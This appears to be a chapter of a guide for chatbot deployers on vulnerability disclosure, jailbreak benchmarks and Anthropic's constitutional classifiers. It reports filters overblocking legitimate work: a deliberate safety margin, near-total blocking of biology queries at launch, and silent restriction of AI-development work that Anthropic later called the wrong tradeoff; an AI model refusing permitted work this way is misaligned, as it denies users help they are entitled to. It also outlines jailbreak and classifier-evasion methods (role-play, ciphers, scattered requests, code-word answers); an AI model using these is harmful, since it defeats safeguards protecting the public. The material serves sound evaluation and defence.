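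If the prompt contains a password or access key, however, anyone who reads it can go straight to the system it opens without using the chatbot. The deployer then has to replace the key and check whether anyone has used it, because rewriting the prompt will not undo the exposure. There is rarely a good reason to put a key in the prompt, since the surrounding software can hold it and contact the other system when necessary without showing it to the model.

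Secret rules are harder to judge. A prompt might include the largest discount the bot may offer, or the answers that make a bank suspect fraud. NatWest's prompt sets the order of its agent's questions, and a fraudster who knew that order could prepare for them. Such a rule may be worth protecting even though knowing it alone does not give an attacker access to anything.

Customers can sometimes discover a rule even if it isn't in the prompt. If a shop's software caps discounts at 15%, a customer may find the limit by asking for a little more each time, but will never get 16%. If the limit exists only in the prompt, the customer may be able to read it and then persuade the bot to exceed it.

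A deployer should remove from its prompt anything that would cause trouble if it appeared on the company's website, because attempts to keep the model from repeating it will sometimes fail.

### From June to December

Pen Test Partners sent its first report to Eurostar's disclosure address on June 11, 2025, and followed up on June 18. Eurostar answered neither message. On July 7 Ken Munro, managing partner of Pen Test Partners, wrote to Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn. About a week later he was advised to use the disclosure programme, which his colleague had done a month before. On July 31 the researchers learned that Eurostar had no record of the report. These dates come from The Register's article, excerpted in Briefly's *Pen testers accused of 'blackmail' over Eurostar AI flaws*.

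After the first email, Eurostar outsourced its disclosure programme and opened a new page with a form, but the old reports were not transferred. Donald wondered how many other reports had been lost in the same way. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) reports that Eurostar later acknowledged overlooking the original email.

In the LinkedIn exchange, according to Security.NL's *Kwetsbaarheden in AI-chatbot maakten omzeilen van guardrails mogelijk*, Munro asked Eurostar to confirm that it had received the reports, and the head of security replied that some people would see this as blackmail. The reply was more guarded than the direct accusation in several headlines, though it is hard to imagine what else it meant. Donald answered that blackmail requires a threat and that there had been none. Pen Test Partners had also already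 sent Eurostar the findings, so it was not withholding them for payment.

Companies have some reason to be wary of strangers who report flaws. In *Beg Bounties*, the security researcher Troy Hunt describes people who send website owners alarming messages about trivial settings in the hope of payment, even where no reward programme exists. Disclosure policies can state in advance what researchers may not do. The policy of Britain's Heritage Fund, for example, forbids them to demand money in exchange for disclosing a flaw, which is very different from asking a company to confirm that it received a report.

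Eurostar told City AM that the chatbot was an experimental service, that it reviews all reports carefully, and that it had promptly addressed any issues found during early testing. It also pointed to its established security governance and its use of outside ethical hackers, but did not say in the quoted remarks whether the hackers had tested this chatbot before launch. The claim that it acted promptly is hard to accept, because Eurostar could not find the first email 50 days after it was sent. Another team may have been working on the flaws in the meantime, as Donald acknowledged.

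It is also unclear how complete the fixes were. Willing reports that Pen Test Partners confirmed them before publishing, but quotes Donald as saying that he did not know how Eurostar had fixed the issues or whether it had fully fixed every one. The researchers may have seen that their original tests no longer worked without learning what Eurostar had changed.

### How to receive a report

*Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, gives detailed advice for this situation. It was published a year after Donald's first email, so Eurostar could not have followed it, but most of the practices it recommends are older.

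A company should publish a policy that tells researchers what they may test, what they must not do and where to send their findings. It should acknowledge each report within a set time, such as two or three business days. By that standard, Pen Test Partners would have heard back by June 16. According to the guidance, the company should also keep these reports separate from ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook or accidentally disclose them. A company that changes its reporting system should keep the old address working and transfer every open case, which would have prevented most of the problems at Eurostar.

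The policy should also promise safe harbour, meaning that the company will treat research within the rules as authorised and will not take legal action over it. Probing a website without permission can break computer-misuse laws, and a researcher who hears the word "blackmail" may reasonably fear a lawsuit. Safe harbour also helps the company, because a frightened researcher may not report a flaw that an attacker could later find.

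CISA recommends updating the researcher regularly during the repair and letting them check the fix before release. Developers should also look for other examples of the same flaw. For Eurostar, that would mean examining every page that displays model output, not just the chat window. The guidance also advises against blanket confidentiality agreements and silent fixes, in which a company repairs a flaw without telling anyone about it. A company too small to manage this process can use an intermediary, such as its national cybersecurity centre.

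Deutsche Telekom's *The chatbot as exploit* describes a vulnerability report that was handled well. In early 2025 the company's security testers found a flaw in Rasa's software, which other companies use to build chatbots. An attacker could take over the server by replacing a model file with a manipulated one. This was far more serious than anything Donald showed at Eurostar. The testers gave Rasa a working demonstration and discussed possible solutions. Rasa confirmed the flaw and wrote a patch, which the testers verified before Rasa released it. The account comes from a company that sells such tests, but the sequence it describes is the one the agencies recommend.

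Flaws in the model itself are harder to report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper sent xAI's safety address a universal jailbreak, a reusable technique that works on most harmful requests, and received only an automated reply. Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work and that users should report them through its products. There, a researcher can flag a bad answer but cannot explain how they produced it.

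A deployer that rents its model can therefore receive a report that only the model's provider can fully act on. The deployer should state in its disclosure policy whether it accepts jailbreak reports, and its contract with the provider should name someone who will respond to the reports it forwards.

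## Measuring jailbreaks: the MLCommons benchmark and the FAR.AI leaderboard, 2026

A deployer can reduce its exposure by choosing a provider whose models are harder to jailbreak. Two projects published comparisons in 2026. MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, measures how often known attacks succeed. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find an attack that works reliably. Both scores depend heavily on which attacks the testers choose, how often they try, and what software they use to grade the answers.

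### The same request with and without the attack

The basic measure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = responses that break the rules ÷ responses evaluated

If testers send 200 attack prompts and 30 responses break the rules, the rate is 15%. But the model might have answered some of those requests without the attack. If it gives 20 harmful answers when testers make the same 200 requests in plain words, the attack has added only ten, or five percentage points.

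For this reason Maple and colleagues, whose MLCommons benchmark appeared in October 2026, send each model every request in plain form and again after rewriting it with a jailbreak technique. They call the difference the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe responses without the attack − share of safe responses with it

The benchmark has 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, from violent crime to defamation. To choose them, the researchers ran a public set of about 12,000 prompts through twelve models. They kept prompts that at least two models had answered unsafely, favoured those that most models had handled safely, and had two people pick the clearest. They applied twelve attacks from published research and online communities, but dropped one attack from the results because the judging software could not handle it. They tested eight popular models with freely downloadable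 weights, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B.

A judge scores each response from 0 to 2 on two scales. One measures how far the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and the other measures how much usable help it gives. For nine of the eleven harms, a 2 on either scale counts as a violation. A response can therefore condemn a crime and still fail because it explains how to commit it.

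Without attacks, 11.08% of responses were unsafe, compared with 18.65% under attack, an average gap of 7.57 points. The three smaller models, with up to 31 billion weights, had a mean gap of about 21 points. If all eight models count equally in the overall average, the mean gap for the five larger ones must have been roughly zero.

Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may have detected the jailbreak and refused because of its form, or they may have failed to interpret the rewritten request. The judge may also have failed to interpret their answers. Maple and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right, and only the first would mean that the models were safer.

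The largest increases came in the fields where models had refused most reliably. Unsafe answers about violent crime rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, and those about weapons of mass harm from 3.65% to 17.85%. A company that tested its chatbot only with plain requests would have thought these were its safest subjects. The starting figures rest on few cases, though, since eight models received 24 requests each and 1.56% is only three of those 192 responses.

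Role-play, which takes no technical skill, and ready-made templates worked best, producing unsafe answers 35.7% of the time. Attacks that ask for the answer inside a structured format came next, at 32.8%. Encodings, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes to the wording all stayed below 15%.

The benchmark covers single text messages to models without a deployer's system prompt, filters or tools. It doesn't test how a model responds to a user who argues for an hour, as the British shop's customer reportedly did. Its grades are also mostly relative. "Good" means an unsafe rate between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of a reference model, so a deployer can't treat it as a guarantee of how often its own chatbot will fail.

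### The judge behind the number

A test of this size produces too many responses for people to read, so another model usually judges them. Maple and colleagues checked their judge against human labels on 859 responses. It passed 16.4% of the harmful responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as harmful. They had tuned it to miss as few harmful responses as possible, which meant accepting more false alarms. The human labels are also imperfect, because although nine people labelled an initial 40 responses and agreed well on the final verdict, only one person labelled each of the rest.

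These error rates can't hold for the benchmark as a whole. If the judge had flagged 37.9% of all safe responses as unsafe, the measured unsafe rate under attack would have been at least 37.9%, even for models that never gave a harmful answer, but it was 18.65%. Presumably the benchmark's responses include a larger share of plain refusals, which are easy to judge, than the set used for checking. Nobody can therefore use the published error rates to correct the 18.65%, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

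Older studies often used a much cruder judge, which counts an attack as successful if the response contains no phrase such as "I cannot help". In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared this method with a model that scores how specific and convincing an answer is. They tried eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests each. For an attack that translates requests into languages rare in training data, the phrase search counted 144 successes out of 150 (96.0%), while the stricter judge counted four (2.7%). The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

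They also sent one model 50 plainly worded requests 100 times each, without a jailbreak. Every request succeeded at least once according to the phrase search, and half did according to the stricter judge. The 100% is inflated, since some answers were incoherent or off topic. The 50% is more worrying, because it suggests that a single refusal shows little about what the model will do when someone asks again.

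A stricter judge isn't necessarily more accurate. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six widely used judges on two sets of responses that people had labelled. JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, agreed with the human labels most often, on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. StrongReject, whose scoring instructions Nguyen and colleagues borrowed, came second. Judges that ask a model for one overall verdict did worse.

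A poor judge can still agree with human labels most of the time. One of Mu's sets contains 330 responses, of which people labelled only 73 as successful jailbreaks, so a judge that always answered "failed" would agree with them 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge agreed with them on 85.5% of this set, but more than a third of the responses it called jailbreaks were failed attempts, so an attack success rate based on its verdicts would be too high.

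One of the two sets came from the JADES team and the other from the team behind JailMeter, another of the judges, so each set might have favoured its makers' idea of success. JADES also won on the JailMeter set, which makes its lead more credible. However, all the responses were in English, and Mu ran five of the judges on a shared model that their developers had not necessarily chosen.

### More tries, more successes

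Some studies count the share of responses that break the rules. Others count the share of requests for which at least one of several tries succeeds. The second number grows with the number of tries, even if the attack gets no better. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, then

chance of at least one success in *K* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues show how unequal numbers of tries can distort a comparison between attacks. On one model, an attack that keeps rewriting the request beat an attack based on nested fiction by 32 percentage points, but the rewriting attack had up to 25 tries per request and the fiction attack had one. When the researchers allowed each attack five tries, the fiction attack did better by 50 points. They had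 also simplified the rewriting attack's search, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

Most attacks also have settings, such as the wording of a template or the number of examples. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026), co-written by Carsten Maple, who led the MLCommons work, compares the best single version of an attack with all tested versions together. One attack uses a second model to refine the prompt. On Mistral-7B, its best version succeeded on 69 of 100 requests, while at least one of nine versions succeeded on 88. The other attack teaches the model a cipher. Its best version succeeded on 81 requests on the same model, and the 36 versions together succeeded on all 100. Across both attacks and three small open models, the gap between the best version and all versions together ranged from 18 to 33 points.

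The average version of the cipher attack succeeded 16% of the time on Mistral-7B, so a headline figure of 81% would exaggerate how well a typical version works. It would also understate what an attacker can achieve over many tries. Part of the gap may come from the judge's errors, though. If a judge wrongly counts 2% of failed responses as successes and its errors are independent, 36 tries would make about half of all requests look like successful jailbreaks even if every try failed.

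The choice of attacks can matter even more. *Proprietary Problems*, a study by Cisco, which sells security products, reports a 2.74% success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for single messages and 24.68% for longer conversations. 0DIN's *LLM Rankings* reports a 36% success rate against the same model because it uses exploits that researchers have already validated. These results are compatible, since Cisco's lower figure covers a fixed set of single messages, while 0DIN's is closer to what happens when attackers share the exploits that work.

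The deployer's settings also matter. In Cisco's tests, turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode was associated with a drop of almost 45 points in the attack success rate in conversations. A deployer that turns reasoning off to save money may be running a model that is much easier to jailbreak than the one whose score it read.

### What a jailbreak costs

FAR.AI measures how much work it takes to find a universal jailbreak, the reusable kind that Barton-Cooper reported to xAI. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, started with 67 techniques, such as role-play framings, appeals to false authority, encodings and fixed follow-up questions. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by an experienced attacker.

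The researchers used 360 harmful requests in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They first tested each combination on eight requests per field. If it worked on at least half of a field's eight, they tested it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on half of those, on all 72 in that field. They called it universal if it then succeeded on at least 75%. A response counted as a success only if three automatic scores showed that it complied, stayed on the subject, and contained enough of the harmful details on a prepared list.

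| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost per find, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | above about $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | above about $14,200, if one exists |

These results date from July 2026. Timm and colleagues attribute the two models' resistance to more than a year of work on layered defences, including filters around the model. The expert did far better than random search, succeeding with 77% of combinations on Grok 4.5, compared with about 6% of random ones. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points more efficiently, since the expert did best in the fields where random search also did well.

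The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the money spent on testing it divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Sixty-three jailbreaks at $58 each come to about $3,650, or $3.65 for each of the 1,000 combinations. The same calculation for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives about $5,000, or $5 per combination. Most of the difference between $58 and $278 arises because fewer combinations worked on Gemini. The rest comes from the higher cost of testing it, so a model can look better defended partly because its provider charges more.

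A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, so the researchers also made a second estimate:

expected cost = price per query × queries per combination × combinations tried before one works × correction for near-duplicates

In this calculation, the attacker tests each combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. Combinations that pass are tested on 95 more, for a total of 103. This is the number needed to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75%, with a 5% chance of accepting a combination whose true rate is 75% and an 80% chance of accepting one whose true rate is 85%. If one combination in ten passes the first test, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries per combination. The last factor raises the cost when the successful combinations are mostly variants of a single trick, because the attacker then has fewer distinct methods of attack.

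For chemical weapons and Grok 4.5, this gives $102, or $719 without the quick first test. When the researchers varied the formula's settings, the dollar amounts changed considerably but the ranking of models never did, so the ranking is the more reliable result.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), presents these figures less carefully. It gives $24 as the price of a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in the cyber field, whereas the second formula gives $206. It says that an attack that worked in every field tested cost $58. But the technical report counts a jailbreak as universal if it works in just one field, and it found none for Grok 4.5 in biology.

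That absence in biology is uncertain. When people checked 600 of the automatic verdicts, the judge had wrongly reported a success in only 2.3% of failed attempts, but it had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, and a third of those in biology. A jailbreak that worked on every biological request would therefore score about 67% on average, below the 75% bar. Some can still pass, since the expert's combinations included ten universal ones in biology for the older Grok 4.3. The defences in biology probably are stronger, because the providers' systems blocked most plain biological requests before the model produced anything, but the test would also have missed some jailbreaks that worked.

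FAR.AI turned its list of techniques into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model's defences must stop every known or easily found combination of these techniques from reliably getting usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Failing the standard is much more informative than passing it, because other providers already block these attacks and version 1.0 leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. FAR.AI considers adaptive attacks especially effective against the best-defended models but too expensive to run at this scale.

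### What zero finds can show

Finding no jailbreak in 1,000 tries doesn't mean that none exists. Suppose a share *p* of all combinations would work. The chance that *n* random tries all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing nothing, set

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If *n* tries produce no successes, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

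For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all 1,000 randomly chosen combinations failed, which puts the success rate below about 0.3%. With more than 100 million possible combinations, some 300,000 could still work. This limit covers only jailbreaks that the test would detect. If the judge and the early rounds discarded half of the real jailbreaks, the limit would double to about 0.6%. The expert's 500 failed combinations don't lower the limit in any simple way, because they were not chosen at random.

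The $14,200 figure uses the same rule. With no successes, the cost formula would divide by zero, so the researchers used three successes, the most they could plausibly have expected from a test that happened to produce none. They give the same amount for both models, and for Grok and Gemini in biology, even though providers charge different prices. The figure is best read as the limit of what this test could detect. It is also an average, so a lucky attacker could succeed on the first try.

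Deployers can use the rule for their own tests. If a shop tries 300 randomly chosen attacks on its bot and none succeeds, it can put the success rate of such attacks below 1%. If Fullpath's bot had blocked all 3,000 attempts that weekend at the Chevrolet dealership, the limit would have been 0.1%. That limit would have applied only to attacks like those, and the attempts were not independent, because the people making them were learning from one another's screenshots.

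FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard with each major release, and all four providers have released newer models since July. The security company Gray Swan began publishing results for some of them in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed about half the time. The true figure may be lower because real requests differ in difficulty. However, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that these safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

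Gray Swan also tests models privately for the companies it ranks. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has often reported how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. Unlike FAR.AI's researchers, these specialists can change their approach as they learn how a model responds.

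In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute, compares two models released six months apart. The older one took about ten minutes to break, using an attack that was already public, and the newer one took more than seven hours. Davies attributes the progress to companies' investment in safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak. The team had still broken every model it tested.

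In 2026 the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak took six hours to develop. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. FAR.AI later tested GPT-5.5 with its 1,500 fixed combinations and found nothing. OpenAI's changes may explain part of the difference, but a specialist who adapts their attacks can also find jailbreaks that a fixed list misses.

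*GPT-5.6*, OpenAI's system card for that family of models, reports more than 700,000 GPU hours spent searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. Even at a dollar an hour, that would cost about fifty times FAR.AI's $14,200. According to a summary of the card by Penligent, a security vendor, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch, some within hours. The testers had much more access than an ordinary customer, so the result doesn't mean that a customer could find one as quickly, but it does make FAR.AI's zero for GPT-5.6 Sol less reassuring.

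Hours are easy to understand but hard to compare, and Davies calls the measure rough. It depends on who is attacking, what they know about the system and which tools they have built for earlier models. The seven hours in 2025 and the six in 2026 therefore don't show that safeguards got worse. If the institute's attackers improved in the meantime, equal times would mean stronger defences. A draft scale described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* tries to rate how much damage a jailbreak could do, which neither hours nor dollars measure.

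For a company with a customer-service bot, Davies's most useful figures may be those comparing two kinds of harmful request to the same model. Breaking its safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours, while breaking those against other harmful requests took about ten minutes. Providers concentrate their effort on the few fields where misuse could kill many people. They give no such attention to a shop's rules about discounts or a bank's rules about investment advice, and a good place on FAR.AI's leaderboard is almost no evidence that a model will follow those rules. The deployer has to write its own test requests, send them with and without attacks, and have people read a sample of the answers.

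## Filters around the model: Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

FAR.AI failed to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 and attributed this partly to filters around the model. Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers. They are language models that classify text as harmful or harmless. The "constitution" is a set of written rules that Anthropic uses to generate the classifiers' training examples.

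### How Anthropic builds them

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of these filters, whose rules list both what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the rules forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals but permit high-school chemistry and questions about household products. The researchers considered the list of permitted content essential for keeping wrongful refusals down.

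A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers that fall under each rule. The researchers create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent new attacks, and add harmless requests from contractors. If a new danger appears, they can edit the rules and generate a new training set without waiting for real examples.

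They train two classifiers on this material. The input classifier scores the user's message, and also learns to block attempts to agree on a code in which the model could answer. The output classifier scores the answer as the model produces it. After each token, it estimates

*p*(the full answer is harmful | the tokens so far)

and the system stops the answer if this probability passes a set threshold. Because training rewards the classifier for predicting the verdict on the whole answer from its opening, it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

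Unlike the model it guards, a classifier doesn't have to carry out the user's request, so a jailbreak can't exploit a conflict between obeying and refusing. The classifier can still make mistakes, but a role-play that changes how the model treats a question won't get past the output classifier unless it also disguises the answer. Sharma and colleagues had tried training the model itself to refuse attacks that testers had found, but what it learned did not carry over reliably, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

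Anthropic's researchers compared the layers by replaying a tenth of the prompts from a large trial. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. The rate was probably this low because many testers had reworded their questions so much that the meaning changed. Refusal training reduced the rate only to 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

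### The trials published in 2025

For that trial, Anthropic invited 405 people through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, and about 183 actively took part. They had two months to find a single technique that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues put the total effort at more than 3,000 hours, with a central estimate of 4,720.

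None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave. Nine contained answers to more than six questions at that level. Some of these successes were doubtful, because testers had learned that the automatic grader gave points to very long answers that were of little use.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable in a customer-facing product. The software developer Simon Willison also objected to counting only universal jailbreaks, because a technique that worked on just some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap.

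One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful answers correctly, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag. As with Eurostar's unchecked messages, the fault was in the software around the filter, so testing the classifier alone would not have revealed it.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version. They used a smaller model, described many more permitted subjects and reset the thresholds. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a difference of 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running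 the model. Wrongful refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, so the average understates the problem for a pharmacy or a garden centre.

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of the system that guarded against chemical-weapons questions. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants later did. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

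Two conditions of the test helped the attackers. An automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to learn that. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, although in normal operation the company could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared. But real attackers have more than a week, and they don't report their results.

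### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the old design. One scatters a forbidden request through harmless text and has the model put it back together. The other has the model answer in code words, so that the output looks harmless to a classifier that can't see the question. Both make the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 fell from 74.2% correct to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. This difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's accuracy less.

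Their remedy was an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It cost 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers, so they put a cheaper check in front of it.

This lightweight check is a linear probe. While a model produces text, it computes many internal numbers called activations, which it normally discards. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. It averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word doesn't trigger it. In an example based on Google's open Gemma models, the probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

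If the probe's score is high, a second classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. Refusing that many exchanges would be intolerable, but the full system flagged only 0.05% of traffic, or about one in 110 of the exchanges the second classifier examined. These figures come from a month of shadow operation, in which the filter ran alongside live traffic.

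The researchers paid people to attack four designs. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks found | Live traffic refused | Relative computing cost of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
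| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The new design clearly uses less compute than the old one, but it is less certain that it is more robust. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, and it took 30 hours to find. At the old design's rate, that many attempts would have produced about 3.7. If the attempts were independent, a filter no better than the old one would still show one or none about 12% of the time.

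Anthropic's announcement of the new version says that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% is the old version's rate as published in 2025. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design for their own tests, it refused only 0.073% of live traffic. Compared with that rate, refusals fell by about a third.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of attacks. The paid testers hadn't found one for the third design in the table either, but experts working outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Whether a bounty turns up a universal jailbreak therefore depends as much on who takes part as on the filter.

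### Why most blocked messages are harmless

When attacks are rare, even a good filter blocks mostly harmless messages. Suppose a customer-service bot receives a million messages, of which one in 10,000 is hostile, and its filter catches 95% of the hostile messages and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others. It would block 95 hostile messages and about 5,000 harmless ones.

hostile messages blocked = 100 × 0.95 = 95

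harmless messages blocked = 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

hostile share of blocked messages = 95 ÷ 5,095 ≈ 1.9%

So about 98 of every 100 blocked messages are harmless. In general, if *r* is the share of messages that are hostile, *c* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless messages that it blocks,

hostile share of blocked messages = *rc* ÷ (*rc* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

Catching every attack would raise the share only from 1.9% to 2.0%. Reducing wrongful blocks from 0.5% to 0.05%, the 2026 system's overall refusal rate, would raise it to 16%.

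A deployer that closes a customer's account after one blocked message will therefore nearly always punish somebody innocent. Repeated blocks are better evidence, but wrongful blocks cluster, because someone who asks a garden centre about rat poison is likely to ask a second question about it. A harmless customer will thus trigger three in a row more often than the roughly one time in eight million expected if wrongful blocks were independent.

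### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin. For Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, it chose to accept more wrongful blocks by making the margin much wider than for any earlier model.

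The margin gives the classifier room for error, so it still blocks a dangerous request that looks slightly more innocent than usual. A weak jailbreak, which moves a request only a little way past the filter, reaches the harmless tasks in the margin but not the dangerous ones beyond it. However, the margin also blocks harmless requests that many other models would help with, such as a programmer asking for help finding ordinary weaknesses in their own code.

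At launch, when the system blocked a request, it told the user and passed the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and outside testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test.

The 5% is the share of sessions across all users in which the filter blocked something, rightly or wrongly. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief took it for a false-positive rate and said that legitimate security work triggered the filter significantly more often. The complaint can still be fair, since security teams ask about software flaws far more often than most users do.

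Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost every biology query blocked. It later rewrote the constitution to set out harmless uses in detail, such as interpreting lab results, and retrained the classifier, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In the company's tests, this cut biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%.

Fable 5.1 followed in September with 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the drop to a policy change that let users look for software vulnerabilities but not write code to exploit them, so the improvement did not come from a more accurate filter alone. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks for Fable 5.2 than for 5.1, and Anthropic calls the safeguards equally robust.

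Anthropic had a commercial reason to hurry. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests among providers' models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that users wanted to rely less on Claude, in part because of these interventions.

Hidden interventions are worse for a deployer because it can't distinguish them from bad answers. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 at first restricted some work on developing advanced language models without notice to the user. Anthropic later made the restriction visible and apologised, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

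### What is left to the deployer

Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. Anthropic lists automated purchasing and scams that involve no malware among the activities its cybersecurity classifiers don't cover, though separate classifiers block some of the listed activities. Asking a bot for a late refund or the details of a neighbour's order doesn't resemble asking for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Recognising either request as abuse takes information that only the shop has, such as its 30-day refund limit and which customer placed which order.

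A shop that rents its model normally can't copy the part of Anthropic's system that is cheapest to run, because it doesn't have access to the model's activations. But it can add its own filter by instructing a second model to check messages. Sharma and colleagues tested this approach with instructions alone, instructions plus step-by-step reasoning, and instructions plus 32 examples. Their trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks than any of these, wrongly refused fewer requests and cost less to run. The comparison concerned chemical weapons, so the shop has reason to expect a weaker filter than Anthropic's but can't estimate from these results how well it would enforce a refund policy.

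A narrow filter may be enough to fix a specific problem. Aesthetify's bot stopped giving false answers after the company blocked one word and added an instruction to the prompt, though a determined user could have tried a synonym.

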